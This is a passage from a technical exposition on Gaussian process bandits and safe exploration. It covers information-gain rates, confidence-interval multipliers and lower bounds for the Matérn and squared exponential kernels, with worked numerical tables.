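These rates apply to a fixed region. Iwazaki's 2025 paper also works out what happens in a ball of radius R. For the Matérn kernel, the main term is

R^(2νd/(2ν+d)) · T^(d/(2ν+d))

times the same logarithmic factor as before. The grid argument explains the power of R. A grid with spacing h has about (R/h)^d points in the ball and leaves a variance of about h^(2ν) between them. Balancing (R/h)^d against (T/σ²)h^(2ν) gives this expression. With ν = 5/2, doubling the radius multiplies the term by 5.7 for five coordinates, by 10 for ten and by 16 for twenty. Halving the lengthscale has the same effect.

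For the squared exponential kernel in a small ball, Iwazaki's bound is a constant times

(log T)^(d+1) / (log(c l²/R²))^d + log T,

where c depends on d. Suppose the ball shrinks as T grows, with R² falling like T^(−1/4). The denominator is then about (¼ log T)^d, and the whole bound becomes a constant times (4^d + 1) log T. The dimension has left the exponent of the logarithm and reappeared in the constant factor, which exceeds a million for d = 10.

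Iwazaki uses this to improve the regret bound for GP-UCB, which gradually concentrates its measurements near the maximum. Iwazaki warns that the bound improves only in its dependence on T. If d grows with T, even as slowly as log T, the hidden constants can make the regret bound grow faster than T, so that it guarantees nothing. Safe exploration also benefits less from small regions than GP-UCB does, because it aims to enlarge the region where it measures.

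### What "exponential in dimension" means

For the squared exponential kernel, adding one coordinate multiplies the rate by log T / log log T. For a fixed budget T, the rate therefore grows exponentially in d, with a base of 3.6 for a thousand measurements and 5.3 for a million. Srinivas and colleagues described the kernel's smoothness as a way to combat the curse of dimensionality. This is also correct, because (log T)^(d+1) eventually falls below any positive power of T when d is fixed.

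For the Matérn kernel, the number of measurements needed to make γ_T small compared with T grows exponentially with d. With constants set to one and ν = 5/2, reducing γ_T/T to one tenth takes 10^(1+d/5) measurements, which is about 16 for one coordinate, 1,000 for ten and 100,000 for twenty. For a fixed T, the rate T^(d/(2ν+d)) does not grow exponentially in d, because it never exceeds T.

For both kernels, the constants also depend on d. The Matérn proof uses a grid with (M+1)^d points but writes its size as M^d, which is correct up to a constant when d is fixed. For d = 20, ν = 5/2, T = 1,000 and σ² = 0.01, the balance gives M ≈ 1.6 and M^d = 10,000, but even the coarsest possible grid, with M = 1, has 2^20 points, or more than a million.

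There are C(m+d, d) monomials of degree m or less in d variables. If m is fixed, this number is a polynomial in d. For m = 3, it is 286 in ten variables and 1,771 in twenty. If m grows in proportion to d, the number grows exponentially in d, and it is 184,756 for m = d = 10.

The lengthscale determines which of the two cases applies. The variance left after degree m is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean d/(4l²) exceeds m. If the lengthscale stays fixed as coordinates are added, the mean grows in proportion to d, so m must grow with it and the count becomes exponential in d. If l grows like √d, the mean stays constant, a fixed m leaves the same variance for every d, and the count is polynomial. However, a longer lengthscale is an assumption about the function, and the safety guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

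### A budget of 1,000 measurements

The table evaluates the formulas at T = 1,000 with all constants set to one. The last column gives a proven upper bound on γ_T for the squared exponential kernel on the unit cube, with lengthscale 1 and noise variance 0.01. It combines the inequality from Vakili and colleagues with the monomial split, so D = C(m+d, d) and δ is the Poisson probability. For each d, we use the m that gives the smallest bound. The monomial split bounds δ directly, without the assumption about eigenfunctions.

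| Coordinates d | Matérn ν = 5/2, T^(d/(5+d)) | Squared exponential, (log T)^(d+1) | Squared exponential, exact rate | Squared exponential, proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 48 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 7 | 330 | 88 | 75 |
| 3 | 13 | 2,277 | 315 | 192 |
| 4 | 22 | 15,728 | 1,127 | 437 |
| 5 | 32 | 108,648 | 4,030 | 846 |
| 6 | 43 | 750,514 | 14,403 | 1,466 |

With this noise, the ceiling from the previous section is 2,308 nats for 1,000 measurements. The familiar formula (log T)^(d+1) almost reaches that ceiling with three coordinates and is nearly seven times as large with four. The true γ_T with four coordinates is at most 437 nats, so the measurements still provide a good deal of information about untried inputs, even though the formula suggests they provide none.

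The formulas also rank the two kernels in the wrong order. With five coordinates, they give 32 for the Matérn kernel and more than 100,000 for the squared exponential, which should have the smaller information gain because it allows only much smoother functions. The squared exponential formula gives the smaller value only after about 10^20 measurements, or about 10^12 if it includes the division by (log log T)^d.

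The Matérn formula gives 100 for ten coordinates and 251 for twenty, but these values can be far too low. A cube with twenty coordinates has about a million corners, and a standard error-correcting code selects 1,024 of them such that any two differ in at least six coordinates and are therefore at least √6 ≈ 2.4 apart. For ν = 5/2 and lengthscale 0.5, the correlation at that distance is below 0.001, so measuring 1,000 of these corners gives an information gain within one nat of the ceiling. The true γ_T for twenty coordinates is about 2,307, nine times what the formula gives.

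The proven bound also stops being useful at seven coordinates, where it reaches 2,376 and exceeds the ceiling. With a shorter lengthscale, this happens with fewer coordinates. At l = 0.5, the bound is already 2,175 with four coordinates and exceeds the ceiling with five. If the lengthscale instead grows like √d, the bound is only 350 with ten coordinates (l = 3.2) and 810 with twenty (l = 4.5).

An asymptotic formula therefore gives no information about a particular budget until T is large compared with a quantity exponential in d. For the squared exponential kernel with ten coordinates and the same noise, (log T)^(d+1) drops below the ceiling only after about 10^17 measurements, and the exact rate with constants set to one does so only after about 3 × 10^9. For the Matérn kernel, the lattice in the lower-bound proof has two points along each edge only when T is at least 2^d. With 1,000 measurements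 and ten coordinates, the lattice is a single point. An engineer with such a budget can get a usable value of γ_T from the greedy rule, which uses the actual lengthscale, noise and region.

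## How information gain enters the confidence multiplier

The posterior mean μ_t(x) is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights z = (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹k_t(x). Each reading is a true value plus a noise term ε_i, so the error at x has two parts:

s(x) − μ_t(x) = [s(x) − Σ z_i s(x_i)] − Σ z_i ε_i.

The bracket is the error that would remain with a perfect instrument. The last sum is the noise that the weights pass on to the estimate. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, show that the posterior standard deviation limits both parts:

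σ_t(x)² = (largest bracket for any function of norm one)² + σ² Σ z_i².

As in the noise-free case, the bracket is therefore at most Bσ_t(x). This is where the B in every multiplier for a fixed function comes from. The identity also gives √(Σ z_i²) ≤ σ_t(x)/σ. The size of the noise part depends on how the engineer chose the inputs.

### Inputs fixed in advance

Suppose the engineer writes down the whole list of inputs before the first flight. The weights depend on the inputs and not on the readings, so they are fixed numbers too. Assume that the noise terms are independent and sub-Gaussian with scale R, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The weighted sum is then sub-Gaussian with scale R√(Σ z_i²), and with probability at least 1 − δ the lower end of the interval is correct for

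β = B + (R/σ)√(2 log(1/δ)).

R is the scale of the actual noise, and σ is the value the engineer puts into the model. Information gain does not appear.

This bound covers only one input x. To cover m inputs, we can allow each a failure probability of δ/m, which adds log m to log(1/δ). With 100 possible settings for each of d coordinates, m is 100^d and log m is 4.6d, so the multiplier grows only like √d.

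### Inputs chosen from earlier readings

Safe exploration cannot choose all its inputs in advance, because the readings determine which inputs are safe to try. The weights then depend on the noise, so the weighted sum of the noise may no longer average to zero.

For example, suppose the true value at some setting is 0. The engineer measures it once, moves on if the reading is positive, and measures it a second time if the reading is negative. Each reading is unbiased, but the second measurement dilutes only negative first readings. The engineer's average is therefore too high by 0.20 noise standard deviations in expectation, which makes the setting look safer than it is.

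Other rules are worse. An engineer could keep testing the same setting until an interval of two standard errors lies entirely above zero. If the true value is exactly 0, this eventually happens with probability 1, and the interval is then wrong. A guarantee for safe exploration therefore has to hold for whatever rule the algorithm uses to pick inputs.

The problem arises because the function is fixed. If it were a random draw from the Gaussian process and the noise were Gaussian, its value at x given the readings would be normal with mean μ_t(x) and standard deviation σ_t(x), whatever rule picked the inputs. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, in this case, the multiplier β_t = √(2 log(Nt²π²/6δ)) is large enough for N candidate inputs. It doesn't contain information gain either, but its failure probability is averaged over random functions.

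### The self-normalized bound

For a fixed function, the standard proof looks for one bound on the noise that works at every input. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Σ z_i ε_i| ≤ (σ_t(x)/σ) · √(εᵀK_t(K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ε),

where ε is the vector of noise terms. The second factor does not depend on x. If the inputs were fixed and the noise had variance R², the quantity under the root would average R² times the effective dimension. The noise can imitate a function in about that many independent ways, and the multiplier has to allow for all of them.

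When the inputs depend on the noise, a betting argument replaces the average. Pick any function g and define

M_t(g) = exp(Σ g(x_i)ε_i/R − ½ Σ g(x_i)²).

M_t(g) is like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets before each measurement that the noise will have the same sign as g(x_i). The algorithm chooses x_i before the noise ε_i occurs, so the expected capital never rises, whatever rule it uses to choose inputs. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a nonnegative capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

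The gambler does not know which function the noise will resemble, and so spreads the initial capital over all functions, weighted as a Gaussian process with kernel k/σ² would weight them. Integrating M_t(g) over these functions gives a total capital of

det(I + K_t/σ²)^(−1/2) · exp(εᵀK_t(K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ε / 2R²).

The determinant is the cost of spreading the bets. If the capital stays below 1/δ, taking logarithms gives

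εᵀK_t(K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ε ≤ R² (log det(I + K_t/σ²) + 2 log(1/δ)).

The log-determinant is twice the information gain at the inputs tried so far, which is at most 2γ_t. The multiplier is therefore

β_t = B + (R/σ)√(log det(I + K_t/σ²) + 2 log(1/δ)) ≤ B + (R/σ)√(2γ_t + 2 log(1/δ)).

It is valid at every input and in every round at once, with a total failure probability of δ.

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori proved this bound in a doctoral thesis in 2013. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a shorter proof and note that later work on kernels largely overlooked the thesis. One example is Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, who argued that the finite-dimensional proof breaks down for kernels with infinitely many features. Their more complicated proof adds an extra 1 to γ_t under the square root. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the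 finite-dimensional proof can be extended to these kernels by applying it to the first N features and letting N grow.

### The multipliers compared

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first multiplier for a fixed function, assuming that no noise term exceeds σ in absolute value. Sui and colleagues used this multiplier for SafeOpt. The table lists the values of the four multipliers for γ_t = 50, B = 1, R = σ, δ = 0.01 and t = 1,000.

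| Multiplier | Formula for β_t | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First bound for a fixed function | √(2B² + 300γ_t log³(t/δ)) | 4,784 |
| Self-normalized bound | B + (R/σ)√(2γ_t + 2 log(1/δ)) | 11.45 |
| Inputs fixed in advance, valid at one input | B + (R/σ)√(2 log(1/δ)) | 4.03 |
| Random-draw function, a million candidate inputs | √(2 log(Nt²π²/6δ)) | 8.09 |

The extra 1 in Chowdhury and Gopalan's version raises 11.45 to 11.55. The first bound is useless in practice because, when |s(x)| is at most 1, its multiplier of 4,784 certifies an input only where the posterior standard deviation is about 0.0002 or less. This is one reason implementations have so often replaced the formula with a constant.

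The number of coordinates affects the self-normalized multiplier through γ_t. The table below uses the proven upper bounds on γ_T from the previous section, for the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, noise variance 0.01 and 1,000 measurements. The last column gives the multiplier for inputs fixed in advance, valid for 100 settings per coordinate.

| Coordinates d | Upper bound on γ_T | β, inputs chosen from readings | β, inputs fixed in advance |
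|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 75 | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 192 | 20.8 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 437 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 846 | 42.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1,466 | 55.2 | 9.0 |

The third column is bounded because the ceiling of 2,308 nats on information gain limits the multiplier to about 69. This limit helps little, since a multiplier of 69 would require a posterior standard deviation of about 0.014, a seventh of the noise in a single reading.

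### Using the realized information gain

An engineer who computes β_t during the experiment can keep the realized log-determinant in the formula instead of replacing it with 2γ_t. This lowers the multiplier more when the measurements are more concentrated. In the last table's four-coordinate case, the bound of 437 nats gives a multiplier of 30.7. If the 1,000 measurements cluster in a small safe region and yield 50 nats, the realized multiplier is 11.45. If they all repeat a single input, the realized gain is 5.8 nats and the multiplier is 5.55. The formula with 2γ_t can also give a larger multiplier because γ_t has to be estimated. If γ_t is 50 nats, the upper bound from the greedy rule can be as high as 79, which would raise the multiplier from 11.45 to 13.9.

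Early in an experiment, using the realized information gain instead of the maximum γ_t does little to reduce the multiplier. After one measurement the realized gain equals γ_1, and with B = 2, R = σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the valid multiplier is 2 + √(4.6 + 9.2) = 5.7. The one-dimensional example in the first section held β at 2. Replacing that value with 5.7 reduces the distance certified on either side of the first measurement from 0.66 to 0.24.

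Safe exploration already uses the realized version. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a racing car and a drone that learn their own dynamics while moving. Each state variable has its own Gaussian process, which takes the states and actions together as input. The paper divides δ by the number of state variables so that all the intervals hold at once. With six state variables, this raises the multiplier only from 11.45 to 11.62.

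### Is the information gain term necessary?

The multiplier grows like √(d log t) for inputs fixed in advance and like √γ_t for inputs chosen using earlier readings. In *Open Problem*, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) asked whether the √γ_t rate is necessary or only a weakness of the proof. They expected that a term of order d log t could replace γ_t under the square root. The two rates already match for linear functions, because γ_t is of order d log t. For the Matérn kernel, γ_t grows like a power of t, so the gap is large.

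To show that exploration ends after finitely many measurements, Prajapat and colleagues assume that β_t²γ_t grows more slowly than the number of measurements t. If β_t² is of order γ_t, then γ_t must grow more slowly than √t. For the Matérn kernel, that holds only if d is less than 2ν, so with ν = 5/2 the input can have at most four coordinates, counting both states and actions. If β_t² grew logarithmically, the assumption would hold for any number of coordinates.

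Tor Lattimore gave a partial answer in 2023 by showing that the √γ_t term is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) points out that this result bounds the error in a direction that corresponds to no actual input, and that its domain grows with the number of measurements. Lattimore's simulations suggested that the term is also unavoidable with separate measurements, but there was no proof. Hu and Simchi-Levi proved it in November 2026 for a kernel they constructed for the purpose.

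The inputs have two coordinates: a number a between −1 and 1, and a position b on a circle. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a kernel on the circle whose waves of frequency l have variance proportional to l^(−2s), with s > ½. The summed kernel's information gain grows like T^(1/(2s)). The true function is −Ba, so it does not depend on b.

The positions on the circle follow a fixed schedule that visits T/20 evenly spaced points in the same order 20 times and spends any leftover rounds at position 0. Only a depends on the noise. The rule for choosing a may use the true function, so it can subtract the true value from each reading to recover the noise exactly. It then sets a to a small negative multiple of a weighted sum of the earlier noise terms, with the largest weights on readings from strongly correlated positions.

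This rule distorts the regression's estimate of the slope in a. To estimate that slope, the regression subtracts from each reading what the other readings predict for that position on the circle. The remainder therefore contains the earlier noise from nearby positions with a minus sign. The chosen values of a contain the same noise, also with a minus sign, so the two vary together across rounds, and the regression fits this shared variation as a slope.

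Each wave on the circle that stands out from the noise adds a similar amount to the square of this false slope, and the number of such waves is of order γ_T. The values of a are so small that the measurements give little information about the slope, so the posterior standard deviation at the test input (a = 1, b = 0) stays above 0.3. With probability at least 6/11, the error there is at least a constant times (B + (R/σ)√γ_T) posterior standard deviations. The true value at the test input is −B and the estimate is too high, so the error is in the dangerous direction.

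Therefore, any multiplier that depends only on γ_T and d and holds for every kernel and sampling rule must include the √γ_T term. Using the realized log-determinant does not help in this example, since Hu and Simchi-Levi show that an interval centred on the posterior mean needs the same order of width even if its multiplier depends on the data.

The result is less relevant to a robot with a few thousand measurements. With s = 1 and σ = 1, the constants in the proof require about 10^12 measurements before the theorem applies, although the effect may well begin much earlier. The sampling rule also uses the true function to choose measurements that make the estimate worse, which no safe exploration algorithm does. A proof tailored to one algorithm could still give a smaller multiplier. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone needs the √γ_T term.

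### More regularization

One way round the term is to change σ. The proof never requires σ² to equal the actual noise variance. It is a regularization parameter, and a larger value makes the estimate respond less to each reading. Whitehouse and colleagues let it grow with the planned number of measurements T. Write ρ for this larger value of σ² and γ_T(ρ) for the information gain computed with it. The multiplier is then

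B + R√((2γ_T(ρ) + 2 log(1/δ))/ρ).

If ρ is about as large as γ_T(ρ), the multiplier stays bounded as T grows. For the Matérn kernel, γ_T(ρ) is of order (T/ρ)^(d/(2ν+d)), so the two are of the same order when ρ = T^(d/(2ν+2d)). Whitehouse and colleagues show that, with this choice, the regret of GP-UCB grows more slowly than T for every ν > ½ and every d. The older analysis established this only for ν > d/2.

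The posterior standard deviation increases as a result, because the model treats each reading as much noisier than it is. For ν = 5/2, d = 5 and T = 1,000, the formula gives ρ = 10 with constants set to one. A single reading then leaves a standard deviation of 0.95 at the input where the engineer took it, compared with 0.10 for σ² = 0.01. With B = 2, an engineer who reads 1.5 at the starting input would need more than 25 such readings to certify even that input. This slow start is tolerable for regret over a long run, but safe exploration has to expand from a few initial inputs and could stop at the first step. Prajapat and colleagues keep σ at the noise level, as SafeOpt does.

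### Breaking the link between inputs and noise

Another approach is to sample so that the multiplier for fixed inputs applies. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues choose every input by the greedy rule, which doesn't depend on the readings, so the sequence is fixed in advance. In optimization, the rule finds an input whose value is within about √(γ_T/T) of the best, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds were of order γ_T/√T, which need not shrink as T grows.

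Safe exploration can follow this rule only while the safe set stays fixed, because updating the set makes the choice of inputs depend on the readings. Working in batches would avoid this. The engineer freezes the safe set, measures at the most uncertain inputs inside it, and then computes new intervals from that batch alone. Given the earlier batches, the new inputs do not depend on the new noise. With ten batches, a million candidate inputs, B = 1, R = σ and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 7.4 regardless of the information gain. However, each interval ignores all data from earlier batches, and the safe set cannot grow during a batch.

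Several optimization algorithms work this way, and Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi note that these algorithms achieve nearly optimal regret. The batching and elimination methods in their work and in Hu and Simchi-Levi's all optimize without a safety constraint.

Splitting the domain into small cubes, each with its own Gaussian process, also reduces the multiplier, because each confidence interval then depends only on measurements from its own cube. But this approach is poorly suited to safe exploration. Measurements in one cube cannot be used to establish safety in the next, so the safe set could never expand from one cube to another.

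### Bounding the energy of the noise

The last approach gives up probability altogether. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, assume a limit E on the sum of the squared noise terms. The noise may be biased, correlated or even chosen by an adversary, and the inputs may depend on it in any way. For a function of norm at most B, the true value at every x then lies within βσ_t(x) of the posterior mean, where

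β² = B² + E/σ² − yᵀ(K_t + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The last term subtracts the part of the combined allowance for function and noise already used to explain the readings. The bound holds with certainty for every positive σ. Lahr and colleagues prove that choosing the best σ separately for each input and each end of the interval gives the tightest interval the assumptions allow.

The drawback is that E normally grows with the number of measurements. If each noise term can be as large as σ, then E = tσ², and with B = 1 the multiplier can reach √(1 + t), which is 3.3 after ten measurements and 31.6 after 1,000. The self-normalized multiplier can reach 8.4 after ten measurements with σ² = 0.01 and δ = 0.01.

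Lahr and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-dimensional test with a squared exponential kernel, up to 1,000 measurements and 1,000 random functions. With few measurements, their intervals were much narrower than those from Abbasi-Yadkori's bound at 99% confidence. After a certain number of measurements, their intervals stopped narrowing, because the assumption behind them doesn't guarantee that averaging similar readings cancels errors. Abbasi-Yadkori's probabilistic intervals kept shrinking and eventually became narrower, but they are valid only if the noise is independent with mean zero, which a drifting sensor would violate.

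The theorem also requires all inputs to be distinct, whereas safe exploration often involves repeated measurements at the same setting to reduce noise. Lahr and colleagues name safety-critical systems as an intended use, but their experiment covers only regression on randomly placed inputs. The method looks most useful for the first few dozen measurements of a safe exploration run, when the intervals have to be valid and there is too little data for averaging to help.

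## How many measurements it takes to shrink the uncertainty

The confidence width at x is 2β_tσ_t(x). A valid multiplier β_t rises with the number of measurements, so the width shrinks only if the posterior standard deviation σ_t(x) falls faster than β_t rises. The maximum information gain γ_T limits how slowly σ_t(x) can fall.

### Adding up the posterior variances

Let x_t be the input measured in round t. The gains from T rounds, each given by the formula behind the greedy rule, add up to at most γ_T:

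½ Σ log(1 + σ_{t−1}(x_t)²/σ²) ≤ γ_T.

The logarithm is concave, so it lies above the straight line between any two of its points. The posterior variance is between 0 and 1, which gives

σ_{t−1}(x_t)² · log(1 + 1/σ²) ≤ log(1 + σ_{t−1}(x_t)²/σ²).

Summing over the rounds gives the inequality that Srinivas and colleagues use in their regret bounds:

Σ σ_{t−1}(x_t)² ≤ 2γ_T / log(1 + 1/σ²).

This holds for any sequence of inputs, but it covers only the inputs that the engineer measured. An engineer who measures one setting 1,000 times satisfies it and learns almost nothing about distant settings. The greedy rule, which always samples the most uncertain input, closes this gap. Under that rule, σ_{t−1}(x_t) is the largest standard deviation anywhere, and this largest value never rises as data come in. After T rounds it is at most the average of the T terms, so at every x

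σ_T(x) ≤ √(2γ_T / (T log(1 + 1/σ²))).

If γ_T is at its ceiling of (T/2) log(1 + 1/σ²), the right-hand side is exactly 1, which is where the standard deviation started.

For a small noise variance this bound is loose. Applying the same averaging argument to the logarithms gives a tighter one:

σ_T(x)² ≤ σ²(exp(2γ_T/T) − 1).

When γ_T is small compared with T, this is close to σ√(2γ_T/T). The table evaluates both bounds for the squared exponential kernel on the unit cube, with lengthscale 1, noise variance 0.01 and T = 1,000. It uses the proven upper bounds on γ_T from the earlier sections. The last two columns show the tighter bound multiplied by 2β, with B = 1, R = σ and δ = 0.01.

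| Coordinates d | Bound on σ_T(x), variance sum | Bound on σ_T(x), tighter | Width, β for inputs chosen from readings | Width, β for inputs fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 47 | 7.6 |

With B = 1 the function lies between −1 and 1, so a width of 2 or more gives no information. With four coordinates, 1,000 measurements bring the standard deviation down to 0.12, but the multiplier for inputs chosen based on the readings makes the interval too wide to give any information. The smaller multiplier in the last column is valid for the greedy rule on the whole cube, but not for a safe explorer whose safe set changes with the readings.

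A counting argument covers safe exploration as well, because it works for any way of choosing inputs. If the confidence width at the chosen input is at least ε, its posterior standard deviation is at least ε/2β_T, so the measurement adds at least ½ log(1 + ε²/(4β_T²σ²)) nats. The number of such rounds is at most

2γ_T / log(1 + ε²/(4β_T²σ²)).

In the one-coordinate case above, at most about 630 of the 1,000 measurements can fall on inputs where the width is 0.5 or more. So an algorithm that measures only such inputs runs out of them before making all 1,000 measurements.

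### The rate for each kernel

For the Matérn kernel, γ_T grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), so √(γ_T/T) falls like

T^(−ν/(2ν+d)).

Halving the standard deviation therefore multiplies the number of measurements by 2^(2+d/ν). For ν = 5/2, this factor is about 7 with two coordinates, 64 with ten and 1,024 with twenty. Vakili and colleagues prove a bound for the greedy rule in optimization that shrinks at the same rate up to logarithmic factors, so it goes to zero for every ν and d.

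For the squared exponential kernel, √(γ_T/T) falls almost as fast as 1/√T, so the factor by which T must grow to halve it slowly approaches 4 as T increases. With ten input dimensions and constants set to one, the factor is still about 7 after 10^12 measurements.

### The distance to the nearest measurement

The factor 2^(2+d/ν) is 4 times 2^(d/ν). The 4 comes from noise, since halving the error of an average takes four times as many readings. The 2^(d/ν) comes from having to measure in more places.

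Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees*, derive the rate from geometry without using information gain. They measure coverage by the fill distance h, the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest measured input. For the Matérn kernel, once h is small enough, the posterior variance everywhere is at most a constant times

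h^(2ν) + σ^(4ν/(2ν+d)) · h^(2νd/(2ν+d)).

The first term is the error that would remain without noise, and the second is the error that noise adds. If the inputs are spread as evenly as possible, h is of order T^(−1/d). The first term is then of order T^(−2ν/d) and the second of order (σ²/T)^(2ν/(2ν+d)). The second term falls more slowly as T grows, and its square root is again of order T^(−ν/(2ν+d)).

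The geometric part remains even when measurements have no noise. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa et al., 2018) notes that the noise-free rate T^(−2ν/d) is already the best possible for worst-case interpolation of such functions. It describes this as a curse of dimensionality, since the number of points needed to reach a given variance grows exponentially in d. For ν = 5/2, halving the standard deviation without noise takes 16 times as many measurements in ten dimensions and 256 times as many in twenty.

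In high dimensions, adding measurements only slowly reduces the largest distance from any point to its nearest measured input. If every point of the unit cube is within h of one of the T inputs, balls of radius h around those inputs cover the cube, so T times the volume of one ball must be at least 1. With 1,000 measurements in ten dimensions, some point is therefore at least 0.46 from every measured input, and a million measurements reduce this lower limit only to 0.23. In twenty dimensions, the limits are 0.85 and 0.60. A smoother function needs less dense coverage, which is why ν appears in the exponent, but the limits on distance hold for any choice of inputs.

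The choice of spreading rule matters much less. Kim and colleagues show that always picking the point farthest from all previous inputs makes h shrink at the best possible rate, and that uniformly random points match this rate up to logarithmic factors. Both results still hold if only a share of the measurements is used for exploration. If that share is one in ten, the guaranteed bound on h in ten coordinates rises by a factor of 10^(1/10), or 26%. Ten times as many exploratory measurements would bring the nearest neighbour only about 20% closer. These results assume that the engineer can measure anywhere in the region, which is not guaranteed in safe exploration.

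### Putting the multiplier back

For inputs chosen from earlier readings, the proven β² grows like γ_T. The squared width β²σ_T² then scales as γ_T²/T, which for the Matérn kernel is

T^((d−2ν)/(2ν+d)).

The exponent is negative only if d is less than 2ν. As the engineer takes more measurements, the bound stays constant at d = 2ν and grows for larger d. The table lists how many measurements it takes to bring the width down to 0.1 for ν = 5/2, with all constants set to one.

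| Multiplier | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β² grows like γ_T | 10^3 | 5 × 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^18 | no finite number |
| β constant | 250 | 630 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The first row gives the number of measurements after which the standard argument guarantees a width of 0.1, though the real error may be that small much earlier. The second row is close to what Vakili and colleagues prove for inputs fixed in advance, where the multiplier grows only like √(d log T). At five coordinates, the second analysis guarantees a width of 0.1 after about 10,000 measurements, while the first gives no guarantee for the same function and instrument. Hu and Simchi-Levi's counterexample leaves open whether the Matérn kernel needs the larger multiplier.

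The threshold has already moved once, because a newer bound on γ_T replaced d(d+1) with d. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, used the older bound, so their condition was d(d+1) < 2ν. With ν = 5/2, only functions of a single coordinate satisfy it. They suspected that the restriction came from the analysis and that progress should be possible for every ν and d. Later algorithms have shown that they were right for optimization.

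Guarantees for safe exploration still depend on the threshold. Prajapat and colleagues bound the number n of planning rounds by the same counting argument. Each round covers H time steps and includes at least one measurement where the width is at least ε, so n can be no larger than

n/(β_n²γ_n) ≤ 8H / (ε² log(1 + H/σ²)),

where β_n and γ_n take account of all the measurements from n rounds. This is where their assumption that β_n²γ_n grows more slowly than n comes in: without it, the inequality may hold for every n.

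### Places to hide a bump

These are upper bounds, and a better proof could lower them. Scarlett and colleagues derived a lower bound that holds for any algorithm, however it chooses its inputs. In their argument, the function is flat except for one bump of height ε, and the engineer has to search for it.

The norm bound B limits how narrow the bump can be. For the Matérn kernel, the squared norm weights each frequency by frequency^(2ν+d), up to constants. Shrinking a bump to width w moves its frequencies up by a factor of 1/w, and working through the integral gives a norm of about ε/w^ν. Setting this equal to B gives w ≈ (ε/B)^(1/ν). The unit cube has room for about (1/w)^d bumps of this width side by side, which is

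(B/ε)^(d/ν)

possible hiding places. At each place, telling a bump of height ε from zero through noise of variance σ² takes about σ²/ε² measurements. The total is at least of order

(σ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν).

With σ and B fixed, this is (1/ε)^(2+d/ν), which gives the second row of the table above when ε = 0.1. The greedy rule therefore has the best possible rate for the Matérn kernel, up to logarithmic factors.

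Squared exponential functions are too smooth for a bump that is exactly zero outside a small region, because its norm would be infinite. Scarlett and colleagues instead use a bump whose frequencies stop at a cutoff of about 1/w and whose tails fade quickly. Its norm grows like exp(c l²/w²), so making the bump narrower soon becomes very expensive. The width can shrink only like l/√(log(B/ε)), and the lower bound is

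(σ²/ε²) · (log(B/ε))^(d/2).

Both bounds hold only when ε/B is small enough, and their constants depend on d, ν and the lengthscale. If the lengthscale is long and ε is moderate, the cube may fit only one squared exponential bump, in which case the argument gives no useful bound.

Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, simplify the proof and add the failure probability δ. They compare two functions. The first has a bump of height 2ε at one place, and the second has the same bump plus another, twice as high, somewhere else. An algorithm that comes within ε of the maximum must give different answers for the two. In the Matérn case only measurements at the second place distinguish them. A measurement where two functions differ by Δ contributes Δ²/(2σ²) to the expected log-likelihood ratio between them, and the total has to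 reach log(1/(2.4δ)) before an algorithm can be right with probability 1 − δ in both cases. Repeating the comparison for each hiding place gives

T ≥ (σ²(M−1)/8ε²) · log(1/(2.4δ)),

where M is the number of places. Reducing the failure probability from 10% to 0.1% multiplies this bound by about four. A high safety level is cheap compared with an extra few coordinates.

Faulty readings make the search longer. Cai and Scarlett also consider an adversary who can alter the readings by a total of at most C, and who changes the reading to zero whenever the algorithm measures inside the bump. Each change uses at most 2ε of that total, so the adversary can hide the bump for about C/(2ε) such measurements, even without noise. For the Matérn kernel, the regret is then at least of order C^(ν/(d+ν)) · T^(d/(d+ν)). This bound applies to deterministic algorithms, including the greedy rule and GP-UCB.

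### A hidden unsafe dip

The same bump turned upside down can make a small region unsafe. Suppose the constraint function s equals ε everywhere, so every input is safe by a small margin. For the Matérn kernel, a constant function on the cube has finite norm. Other functions within the norm bound B equal ε except near one of about (B/ε)^(d/ν) places, where they dip to −ε. To certify the whole region, the engineer has to check every one of these places. With ν = 5/2, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and constant factors set to one, there are 100 places in five input dimensions, 10,000 in ten and 100 million in twenty.

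For a single input x, an exact version needs no unknown constants. Let v = s(x) be the safety margin there, and subtract a multiple of the kernel function centred at x:

s̃ = s − 2v k(·,x).

Since k(x,x) = 1, the new function has the value −v at x and is unsafe there. The inner product of s with k(·,x) is s(x), so its squared norm is

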